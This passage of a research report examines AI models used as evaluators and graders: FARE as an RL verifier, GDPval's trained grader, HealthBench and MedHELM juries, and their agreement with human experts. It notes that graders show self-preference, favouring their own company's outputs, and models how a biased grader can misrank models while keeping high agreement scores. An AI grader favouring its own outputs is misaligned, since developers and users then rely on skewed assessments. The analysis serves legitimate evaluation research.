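| Llama 3.1 8B | BigCodeBench | 31.7 | 41.8 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BigCodeBench | 46.7 | 49.0 | 60.2 |

A perfect evaluator would pick a correct answer whenever at least one of the ten was right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, FARE-20B achieved about 91% of the possible improvement for Llama 3.1 8B. The evaluator training clearly mattered here. When both models had to write a critique first, FARE-20B reached 49.9% and gpt-oss-20B only 29.8%.

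FARE's training gave it an advantage on MATH, however. Salesforce had used problems from the same dataset to make training examples, and Llama 3.1 8B was one of the 12 models that supplied the answers. The team removed training text that overlapped with the benchmarks, so FARE had presumably not seen the exact test problems, but it had been trained on similar ones and on Llama's mistakes. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, FARE achieved 40% of the possible improvement for Llama and 18% for the stronger Qwen model.

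FARE-20B's choice beat a single answer in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes by less than a tenth of a point. FARE-8B's choice was sometimes worse. On CHAMP, another set of competition problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 75.2% to 70.0%, so a small evaluator can make results worse when the model it checks is stronger.

### Supplying the reward in reinforcement learning

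Xu and colleagues also used FARE to train a model, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question, here eight, and each answer gets a reward r. The training then compares each answer with its group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a simplified case where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and three of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8.

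For questions with known answers, developers commonly assign the reward with a program that compares the model's answer to the known answer as text. If the known answer is 1/2 and the model writes 0.5, a simple program marks it wrong. In the example above, such an error would leave only two answers with a reward and give the third correct answer an advantage of about −0.6, so training would make that answer less likely. An evaluator can recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, so FARE replaced the program as a reference-based verifier.

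After 120 training steps with FARE-20B, the model's average score on six benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge had risen from 34.3 to 45.2. That increase of 10.9 points is the effect of the whole training run, and the model would have improved with a cruder verifier too. The verifier's own contribution is the difference between runs with different verifiers. Xu and colleagues report it as a relative gain of 14.1% over string matching and 9.4% over General-Verifier, an earlier model trained for this job. The scores for the other verifiers follow from the published percentages:

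| Verifier used in training | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.3 |
| String matching | about 39.6 |
| General-Verifier | about 41.3 |
| FARE-8B | about 43.1 |
| FARE-20B | 45.2 |

String matching accounts for about 5.3 points of the increase, and replacing it with FARE-20B as the verifier adds about 5.6, roughly half of the total gain.

Here FARE replaced a program, not human reviewers. The run produced at least 120,000 answers, and a person who spent a minute on each would need about a year of full-time work, so no developer would have people do this job. People had already supplied questions with known answers.

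The comparison doesn't include a run with gpt-oss-20B as the verifier, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from Salesforce's evaluator training and how much from using any capable language model. On VerifyBench-Hard, a test of difficult comparisons with a known answer, FARE-20B scores 85.1%, close to gpt-oss-20B's 83.6%, while a rule-based checker scores 32.5%. The training made more difference at the smaller size, with FARE-8B scoring 78.4% compared with 70.9% for the standard Qwen3-8B.

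Small general models can do much of this work without evaluator training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, as judges of answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions. Each model was given the correct answer. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right in 89.55% of 64,824 judgments when its reply was limited to ten tokens, or a few words. Qwen3-4B, with under a third as many weights, reached 87.81%.

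Those percentages overstate the judges' skill, because many of the answers were correct to begin with. The two models that wrote the answers solved 95% and 82% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 89% there. Skill at checking answers also didn't carry over to judging qualities such as tone and helpfulness. When the judges rated conversations from MT-Bench, Phi-4 fell to ninth place, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, came first with 0.57.

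High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee a useful reward. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from several sources and compared the resulting models on 12 benchmarks. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model, scored 80.8% on JudgeBench, but the model trained on its scores had the lowest average, 59.7%. The average was 67.5% when Qwen3-8B itself wrote a rubric for each question and a judge with 1.7 billion parameters applied it. Training the rubric writer as well raised this to 69.3%. FARE has improved another model through training, which is a more relevant test than benchmark accuracy, though only on questions with known answers.

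### Comparison with general models

Evaluator training improved gpt-oss-20B on most of the tests that Xu and colleagues ran, but larger general models often did better without it:

| | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 59.43 | 64.29 | 70.29 | 84.86 |
| PPE Correctness | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
| When2Call | 61.33 | 76.67 | 70.00 | 75.78 |
| ProcessBench | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

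After training on 2.5 million examples, FARE-20B judged 17 more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs correctly than its base model did. A general model from the same family with six times as many weights judged 38 more correctly, and GPT-5 judged 89 more. The training helped most with finding faulty steps and judging tool use, where FARE-20B matched GPT-5. These are narrower skills, and Salesforce had made or gathered a lot of training data for them, including preference pairs from When2Call.

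Xu and colleagues ran the gpt-oss models on their low reasoning setting, because evaluation often has to be fast, but ran GPT-5 on its default medium setting. Part of GPT-5's lead may therefore come from longer reasoning, and gpt-oss-20B might have scored closer to FARE-20B on a higher setting.

General models have moved further ahead since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, scoring above 95% on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked general models as judges of longer conversations using chess's Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points and GPT-5.5 second with 1,867. gpt-oss-20B, the model that FARE-20B is built on, came last with 762. The benchmark left out trained evaluators, so FARE has no score, but its training would have to improve gpt-oss-20B far more than it did on JudgeBench to close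 the gap of nearly 1,200 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 also generated and checked the test material, which may have helped its ranking.

A trained evaluator from AWS is better evidence for training. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had several large models evaluate answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between chatbots. The models gave separate verdicts and discussed their disagreements, and a final judge decided if they still disagreed. In one case, the question was how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take four hours. Both answers were 16 hours, and one panel member pointed out that both were wrong because shirts dry at the same time.

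Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the right verdict and trained a single model, Qwen3-14B, to write such discussions by itself. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices small but important errors, rose from 72.3% to 87.5%. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 86.2% to 91.3%, compared with 94.5% for the full panel, which has 260 billion weights in total.

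JudgePanel scored 74.5% on JudgeBench, the highest score in the comparison. That figure isn't comparable with FARE's 64.29, because Qian and colleagues used 620 pairs and did not require the verdict to be right in both orders of each pair. With that requirement, JudgePanel scored 68.0%. The general models it beat were fairly weak, since the strongest was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights. That model still ranked above all eight earlier trained evaluators on average, and Qian and colleagues conclude that specialised judges do not consistently outperform general ones.

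### Criteria outside the training data

Doubts about trained evaluators go back to the first ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four early evaluators, including Prometheus. Each did well on test data similar to its training data. Prometheus beat GPT-4 at the 1-to-5 ratings it had trained on, with a correlation of 0.86 to GPT-4's 0.74. But when it had to choose between two answers, it was right on only 25% of one test set, compared with 84% for GPT-4.

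The trained evaluators also did poorly when the wrong answer was better written than the correct one. On four sets of such pairs from the LLMBar test set, they chose correctly between 17% and 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. Changing the instructions hardly affected their results. Auto-J, for example, did no better at detecting made-up facts when the prompt was specifically about facts. Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned language models into classifiers for one task. A much smaller text classifier came close to the evaluators on several of their own test sets.

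Those evaluators are obsolete, and Salesforce's broad mixture of tasks and rubrics is partly an answer to this problem. But Biskupski and Kleber's more recent *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found similar weaknesses. It compared five specialised models with Qwen2.5 7B, a general model similar in size to most of them, on custom criteria such as whether an answer could damage a brand's reputation. Each specialised model did worse on average than the general one.

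However, four of the five were safety filters, designed to detect fixed kinds of harmful content rather than to apply custom criteria. One, Granite Guardian, beat the general model in four of the six categories that fell within its purpose. The fifth, Prometheus 2, accepts custom criteria but had to give yes/no verdicts in a format it had not been trained on. The study used 534 items and a single human annotator. It is good evidence against using a filter as a general judge, but little evidence about evaluators like FARE, which it did not include.

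*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a more realistic task, predicting which of two pieces of code a working programmer had preferred. On code completions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 55.6% of the time and the best trained evaluator, Skywork Critic, was right 48.6% of the time. On a small sample, the majority view of human annotators matched the programmer's choice 83% of the time. Many of the trained evaluators' errors came from position bias. When the researchers counted only the cases in which a judge gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped, Skywork Critic's accuracy rose to 63.3%, and the general models lost most of their lead.

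### Reasons to train a small evaluator

A team may still prefer a small evaluator on its own machines to the most accurate model available. Laddha and colleagues write the cost of judging N answers with a commercial model as

N · (α · B_in + β · B),

where B_in and B are the numbers of tokens the judge reads and writes, and α and β are the prices per token. At a cent per answer, the 120,000 answers in Salesforce's training run would cost $1,200 to check, and a developer may need dozens of such runs. A local model also keeps customers' conversations inside the company. And it stays the same until the team replaces it, whereas a provider can change a commercial model without notice. If the support bot's average score drops after such a change, the team can't tell whether the bot got worse or the judge got stricter.

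Speed matters most when the evaluator is part of another process, such as reinforcement learning or a check on answers before customers see them. FARE can save time by skipping its critique and giving only a verdict, because Salesforce removed the critiques from 40% of the smaller model's training examples and 60% of the larger one's. FARE-8B's score on JudgeBench rises from 55.7% to 60.0% without the critique, so its written reasons seem to contribute little to its verdicts. FARE-20B depends on its reasoning for harder tasks, and its score on ProcessBench falls from 84.4 to 73.3 without it.

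All of these are arguments for running a small model locally, and they apply equally to gpt-oss-20B without further training. To justify the expense of training, an evaluator has to beat the model it started from on the team's own task. The most convincing gains come from narrow domains. Salesforce created FARE-Code by giving FARE-20B one more round of rejection sampling on 15,000 pairs of programming answers. The models were compared on judging the quality of software tests, where a verdict has to be correct whichever order the two candidates are shown in. FARE-20B scored about 12 points higher than gpt-oss-20B, and FARE-Code added another 10. These gains imply scores of roughly 34% for gpt-oss-20B and 56% for FARE-Code, while the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 32%.

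Fifteen thousand labelled pairs are more than most product teams have, and the evidence on training with fewer is mixed. Qian and colleagues raised JudgePanel's JudgeBench score from 74.5% to 77.9% with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets, but first ran the full panel on those examples to produce discussions for training. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four general models directly on labels from 17 datasets. With 256 labels per dataset, two models improved slightly and two got worse. With the full training data, about 37,500 pairs, the agreement of a 4-billion-weight model with the labels rose from 63.8% to 72.9%, above that of a 27-billion-weight model without this training.

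Cao and colleagues tested a way for teams with few labels to adjust the judge without retraining it. They asked it to compare two answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and used the labels only to learn how much each quality should count. With 256 labels per dataset, this improved all four models by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The method needs fewer labels but more computing, since asking about every quality with the answers in both orders takes 174 calls to the judge for each pair.

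Whether human labels improve a judge depends on why it makes mistakes. In *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), fine-tuning on 256 human labels raised accuracy on LLMBar from 44% to 88%, but the same number of labels did not help on JudgeBench. LLMBar's wrong answers are attractive for superficial reasons, and a judge can learn to stop rewarding those from a few hundred examples. JudgeBench requires the judge to work out which answer is correct, and a few hundred verdicts don't teach it the mathematics it needs to do that.

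A team can also use a small evaluator for most answers and a stronger general model for the rest. In 2024, Huang and colleagues measured how much probability the small evaluator gave to its own verdict and sent the least confident cases to GPT-4. The combination was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone and halved the spending on GPT-4. This method can't catch cases where the small evaluator is confident and wrong, so a team has to include some confident verdicts when it compares the evaluator's verdicts with human ones.

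## How OpenAI trained a grader to stand in for professional experts

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark that measures how well AI models do professional work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants, film editors and concierges, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Models have to produce the files a professional would hand over, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and videos. Judging these files takes much longer than judging the chat answers and maths solutions that Selene Mini and FARE handle. OpenAI paid professionals to judge them, then trained an evaluator to imitate those professionals.

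### How experts compare the work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The professionals based the tasks on their own past work and supplied a request, any files needed to carry it out, and a finished deliverable. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to turn a list of steps and some screenshots into a polished PDF guide to handling reservations. OpenAI released the requests and files for 220 tasks, five per occupation, and the grading results below come from that set. The professionals estimated that these tasks took them 404 minutes on average.

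To grade a model, OpenAI gave the request, the files and two unlabelled deliverables to an expert in the same occupation. One deliverable came from the model and the other from a professional. The expert picked the better one or declared a tie, and explained why in writing. OpenAI removed model names from the file names but didn't change the content, so experts could sometimes guess the source. For example, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

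The best of the seven models tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. The experts often disagreed with one another. When OpenAI showed other experts the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of their ratings.

### What human grading costs

A comparison took more than an hour on average. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes, which comes to about $86 at the median US wage for the occupation. The true cost was probably higher, since OpenAI had recruited unusually experienced people.

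OpenAI collected three deliverables from each model for each task, and three experts graded each one:

220 tasks × 3 deliverables × 3 experts = 1,980 comparisons.

Grading one model takes about 3,600 hours and costs $170,000, at 109 minutes and $86 per comparison. This estimate is on the high side, because experts work faster once they know a task and can rank several models' deliverables in one sitting. But even at an hour per comparison, grading would take 1,980 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and cost roughly $94,000. A developer can't spend that on every new version of a model.

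Review time also limits how much a professional gains from using a model at work. Suppose the professional asks the model first, checks the result, and does the job by hand if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time,

where w is the share of comparisons that the model wins. GPT-5 finishes a task about 90 times faster than a professional, and its w is 39%. The whole process therefore takes about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If an evaluator could do the review instantly and without mistakes, the process would be about 1.6 times faster.

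### The trained grader

OpenAI based its automated grader on GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting and trained it to compare deliverables as the experts do. The grader gets the request, the reference files, the two deliverables and a rubric. According to Patwardhan and colleagues, experts wrote the rubrics, and someone from the task's occupation reviewed them. A model then suggested improvements, and an expert checked every revision. People still do a lot of work for each task, but they don't have to repeat it for each new model. The paper gives few details about how OpenAI trained the grader.

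To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues turned each verdict into a number: 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the professional's was better, and 0.5 for a tie. For an expert's verdict H and the grader's verdict A,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|.

Agreement between the grader and an expert is 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they give opposite verdicts, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. The same formula applies to two experts who graded the same deliverable. Over three runs, the grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%, while the experts' agreement with each other was 70.8%.

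Two simple rules give a baseline for these figures. A grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, because ties earn half credit. A grader that always preferred the professional's work would do better, since the professional usually won. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and the four OpenAI models won 29% on average. The second grader would therefore score 87.5% on GPT-4o's deliverables and 71% across the four models, minus half the share of ties in each case.

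The grader's 66% is therefore weak evidence of skill, although that figure also covers models from other companies, and the rule would do worse on Claude. A figure corrected for chance would be more informative, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't give one because they consider Cohen's kappa less suited to verdicts with three ordered values. Weighted versions of kappa exist for such verdicts.

The results leave out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader often failed to grade them or was likely to grade them unreliably. The grader has no internet access, so it can't check a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks. It also handles sounds other than speech poorly, and some documents render differently because it lacks the right fonts.

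A more serious weakness is that the grader agreed less with experts when judging work by capable OpenAI models. This is partly because good work is harder to tell apart from a professional's, and experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models' work. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement when judging other companies' models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to self-preference, the tendency of models to favour their own outputs.

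OpenAI offers the grader because expert grading is expensive, but still recommends expert comparison and does not consider the grader "a full substitute". The grader can't handle every task, and it is least reliable on the models that OpenAI most needs to evaluate.

### Ranking models with an imperfect grader

A benchmark can rank models correctly even if many individual verdicts are wrong, and it can fail to rank them even when its grader often agrees with experts. For example, a rule that always prefers the professional's work would agree with experts up to 71% of the time on OpenAI's models, but would give every model a win rate of zero.

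Whether wrong verdicts spoil the ranking depends on whether they are random. Suppose experts prefer a model's work in a share w of comparisons, and a grader gives the same verdicts except that it reverses a random share e of them. Ignoring ties, the model's measured win rate is

(1 − e) × w + e × (1 − w).

If e is 12%, a model with a true win rate of 45% would have a measured win rate of 46%, and one with a true rate of 40% would measure 42%. The gap shrinks, but the better model stays ahead. Chance can still reverse their order, but this becomes less likely as the number of comparisons grows. Near a win rate of 50%, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points for 220 independent comparisons and 1.1 points for 1,980. The standard error for OpenAI's design lies between these figures because the nine verdicts on each task are not independent.

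Now suppose the grader judges like a typical expert but likes the way model B lays out documents, and so turns some of B's losses into wins. Any two experts agree about 71% of the time. Ignoring ties again, another expert would agree with the original verdict 71% of the time and with the reversed one 29% of the time. Each reversal therefore lowers expected agreement on that comparison by 42 points. To bring average agreement on B's work down by five points, the grader has to reverse about 5/42, or 12%, of its verdicts. All of them go in B's favour, so B's win rate rises by 12 points:

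| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' verdicts | 45% | 40% |
| Grader with 12% random reversals | 46% | 42% |
| Grader that favours B's style | 45% | 52% |

The grader in the last row ranks the two models in the wrong order. It agrees with experts 66% of the time on B's work and still 71% on A's, so its average agreement is only about 2.5 points below the experts' agreement with each other. A 12-point shift would also be large for GDPval, where GPT-5's win rate was only 3.8 points above that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

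The bias could be even larger. If the grader's preference for B's style affects only close calls on which experts split evenly, it doesn't lower the grader's agreement with experts at all. Adding tasks would make the measured win rate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias, because the same preference affects the new tasks.

To find such a bias, a developer has to compare each model's win rate according to the experts with its win rate according to the grader. OpenAI's breakdown of agreement by model shows which models the grader and the experts disagree on more, but not which side the grader favours.

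Random errors matter more when someone needs a verdict on a single piece of work. The grader's mistakes would cancel out over 220 tasks, but that doesn't help a professional decide whether to send a client GPT-5's spreadsheet.

### How later GDPval results were graded

Models have improved quickly on GDPval. In a 2026 poster, Patwardhan and colleagues report that the best model wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with professionals. They still call the automated grader experimental.

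OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) lists higher scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI doesn't name the graders in the results table, which makes the comparison between companies hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's 4.6-point lead over Claude could come from expert graders' judgments or from a grader's modest preference for OpenAI's style.

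By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped GDPval from the results tables in its launch announcement for a new flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Among the results for professional work, it listed the Intelligence Index, a score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The index combined several benchmarks, which at the time included GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's own version of GDPval.

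GDPval-AA uses the same 220 tasks but replaces the experts with prompted judges and leaves out the professionals' deliverables. A judge compares the work of two models, and many such comparisons give each model an Elo rating. The ratings therefore rank models against each other but can't show whether any matches a professional.

The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis said it had tested that judge for self-preference. That test can reveal whether the judge favors its own outputs, but not whether its verdicts match those of lawyers or nurses.

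Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. For each comparison, the system picks one of three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and hides which models produced the work. It sends tasks with audio or video to the Google judge, which can process them directly. Using several judges reduces the effect of a bias that only one of them has. If one judge added 12 points to a model's win rate and handled a third of the comparisons, the model would gain about four points overall. Using several judges doesn't reduce the effect if all three give higher scores to the same kind of polished formatting.

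Artificial Analysis also allows for unreliable verdicts when it calculates the ratings, using a method called Crowd-BT. In its standard form, this method adds a number q for the quality of the judging to the Bradley–Terry formula. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability that A's work is better than B's, then

P(the judge picks A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p).

This is the formula for random reversals with q in place of 1 − e, so the method can undo the shrinking of gaps between models, but it can't remove a preference that the judges share. Artificial Analysis estimates q from earlier GDPval-AA verdicts, which came from model judges. A shared preference makes the judges' verdicts more consistent, so it could make the judging look better than it is.

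The leaderboard's margins of error also cover only the luck of which comparisons the system sampled, not the possibility that experts would have ranked the models differently. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points either way, and a nine-point lead means winning only about 51% of comparisons.

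Artificial Analysis's description of GDPval-AA doesn't mention checking the judges against experts. The company has since removed the benchmark from its Intelligence Index, though it still publishes the ratings. Other testers have had to find their own grader or depend on OpenAI's. Inspect Evals, an open collection of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes the GDPval tasks but relies on OpenAI's grading service for the win rate unless users supply their own scoring method.

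OpenAI's 66% agreement figure doesn't apply to these newer judges, since it describes a different grader assessing the work of 2025 models. The baseline has also changed, because once a model wins most of its comparisons with professionals, a grader that always prefers the model will agree with experts most of the time.

Checking a new judge would cost much less than grading a model in full. Getting one expert verdict on each of the 220 tasks would take about 400 hours and cost $19,000 at OpenAI's first-review rates. If the true rate of agreement between the judge and the experts were around 70%, this would measure it to within about six percentage points. Checking for bias towards particular models would cost more, because the experts would have to judge enough of each model's work to estimate a separate win rate for each.

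## Automated grading of medical answers

HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI published in May 2025, measures how well language models answer questions about health. Physicians wrote down in advance what an answer to each question should and should not contain, and a language model checks answers against their lists, so experts don't have to judge every new model's work from scratch, as they did for GDPval.

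The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message for the tested model to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria, each of which can add up to 10 points, or subtract up to 10 if it describes a fault.

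### From a conversation to a score

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark, illustrates the scoring with a simplified example. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The tested model explains why doctors prescribe insulin, lists the warning signs of low blood sugar, mentions that modern pens have very fine needles, and tells her to follow her doctor's dosing instructions. The grader then checks six criteria:

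| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | +5 | Met |
| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | +7 | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Met |
| Recommends consulting a professional about doses | +4 | Met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | Not met |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | Not met |

For each criterion, the grader reads the conversation and the answer again and returns a separate verdict, so a single answer can take 10 to 20 calls. The score is

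points for the criteria met / sum of the positive points = (5 + 7 + 6 + 4) / 22 = 1.

An answer that ignored the fear of needles would score 16/22, or 0.73. One that covered all four topics but invented a medical fact would score (22 − 8)/22, or 0.64. The model's overall score is its average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Most of these criteria concern whether the answer mentions something, which the grader can determine by reading it. Applying the criterion about fabrication also requires enough medical knowledge to recognise an invented fact.

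HealthBench's scoring favors thorough answers, with completeness accounting for 39% of its criteria and accuracy for 33%. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 0.13, while OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60. The physicians probably wrote much shorter answers, since a difference in medical knowledge could hardly explain so large a gap. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Apertus-70B, on medical data. Its HealthBench score rose by 9.9 points, but by only 4.6 after they adjusted for the length of its answers.

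### The grader's agreement with physicians

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its judgments with physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the physicians' judgments from this comparison, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged the same case. The data covers only 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it doesn't test the grader on the tens of thousands of more specific ones.

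The measure of agreement is *macro F1*. Let a be the number of cases that both raters mark as met, d the number that both mark as not met, and b the number on which they differ. Then

F1(met) = 2a / (2a + b), F1(not met) = 2d / (2d + b),

and macro F1 is the average of the two. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that uses the same measure, explains that the averaging keeps the more common verdict from dominating. This matters for HealthBench, because the physicians marked 77% of cases as met. A grader that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

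A grader that gave out verdicts at random in the right proportions would score 0.5, so figures that look respectable can be close to chance. If both raters mark the same share of cases as met, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa)/2, which makes it possible to translate the results into Cohen's kappa. The ranges across HealthBench's seven themes, such as emergency referrals and global health, come from Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*:

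| | Macro F1 | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and physicians, all themes together | 0.709 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 and physicians, by theme | 0.572–0.706 | 0.14–0.41 |
| Physicians with each other, by theme | 0.569–0.730 | 0.14–0.46 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. At the low end of the range, however, physicians' agreement with each other was only a little better than chance, so matching it is weak evidence that a grader can replace a physician.

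Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas traced some of this disagreement to the test conversations. When a conversation lacked necessary information or was ambiguously worded, physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time. The rate was 13.4% when the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Clearer conversations could remove some of the disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

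HealthBench scores also change with the grader, so they are comparable only if they come from the same one. When Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the grader, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from OpenAI's published 0.16 to 0.22, while o3's fell from 0.60 to about 0.51 on a sample of 250 conversations. Random grading errors would shrink the gap between weak and strong models in the same way. On a harder subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.02 to 0.21.

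### MedHELM's jury of models

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 35 sets of medical tasks, including 13 that call for free-text answers. A jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B rated those answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and each answer's final score was the average of its nine ratings. To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 answers from two of the task sets.

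Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings vary between answers with how much raters differ on the same answer. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. They also tested BERTScore and a version of ROUGE called ROUGE-L:

| | Jury and clinicians | ROUGE-L and clinicians | BERTScore and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
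|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (31 answers) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Patients' questions (25 answers) | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Both | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians better than clinicians agree with each other, 0.47 to 0.43. But the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69, so the difference could easily be due to chance. BERTScore also exceeds 0.43, though nobody would use it in place of a clinician. The comparison also favours the jury because it measures the jury against the clinicians' average rating, in which individual quirks partly cancel out, but measures clinicians against each other one pair at a time.

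Evaluator models get stronger results on a narrower question. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten models to judge whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries. The jury's kappa with the majority verdict of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, though these intervals also overlap. The task requires careful reading more than medical knowledge.

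### A review of 49 studies

HealthBench and MedHELM have been checked more thoroughly than is usual in this field. Li and colleagues searched for studies published up to January 2026 that used models to evaluate medical text. A keyword filter removed 11,006 of the 11,727 records they screened before anyone read a title. They included 33 studies from the remaining records and another 16 from citations and other sources, for a total of 49.

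Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts to check the evaluator, and the other 36 used a median of three. Of all 49 studies, 36 reported no tests for bias. Only one system had reached production, and it answers questions about genetics rather than evaluating patient care. Li and colleagues say companies use evaluators more widely than the published studies suggest but rarely disclose how they checked them.

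The review also reports that agreement falls as tasks demand more judgment:

| Task | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| Structured documentation and extraction | 0.82–0.93 |
| Summaries and reports | 0.64–0.79 |
| Diagnosis, safety and other complex reasoning | 0.47–0.71 |

The pattern is plausible, but these numbers are poor evidence for it because they mix different measures. The top row includes an intraclass correlation of 0.82, raw agreement of 92%, and the share of outputs that one study found usable (93%), which doesn't measure agreement. The bottom row includes HealthBench's macro F1, where chance is about 0.5, and MedHELM's intraclass correlation, where chance is 0. MedHELM's own results show the opposite pattern, since the jury did worse on clinical notes than on patients' questions.

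Comparisons within a single study avoid mixing different measures. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had a judge model choose between two medical answers on five criteria. Its kappa with clinicians was between 0.57 and 0.61 on four of them, including clarity and clinical soundness, but only 0.31 on safety. The clinicians' kappa with each other on safety was also 0.31.

GPT-4 agreed with human voters on MT-Bench more often than the voters agreed with each other, and some of the physicians' disagreement comes from badly specified questions. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe disagreement between experts as a fundamental ceiling on an evaluator's performance.

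### Errors shared by evaluator and model

When HealthBench came out, Girish Nadkarni, head of artificial intelligence at Mount Sinai's medical school, warned that grading by a model "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care*. Li and colleagues centre their argument on this risk, which they call the "shared ignorance problem".

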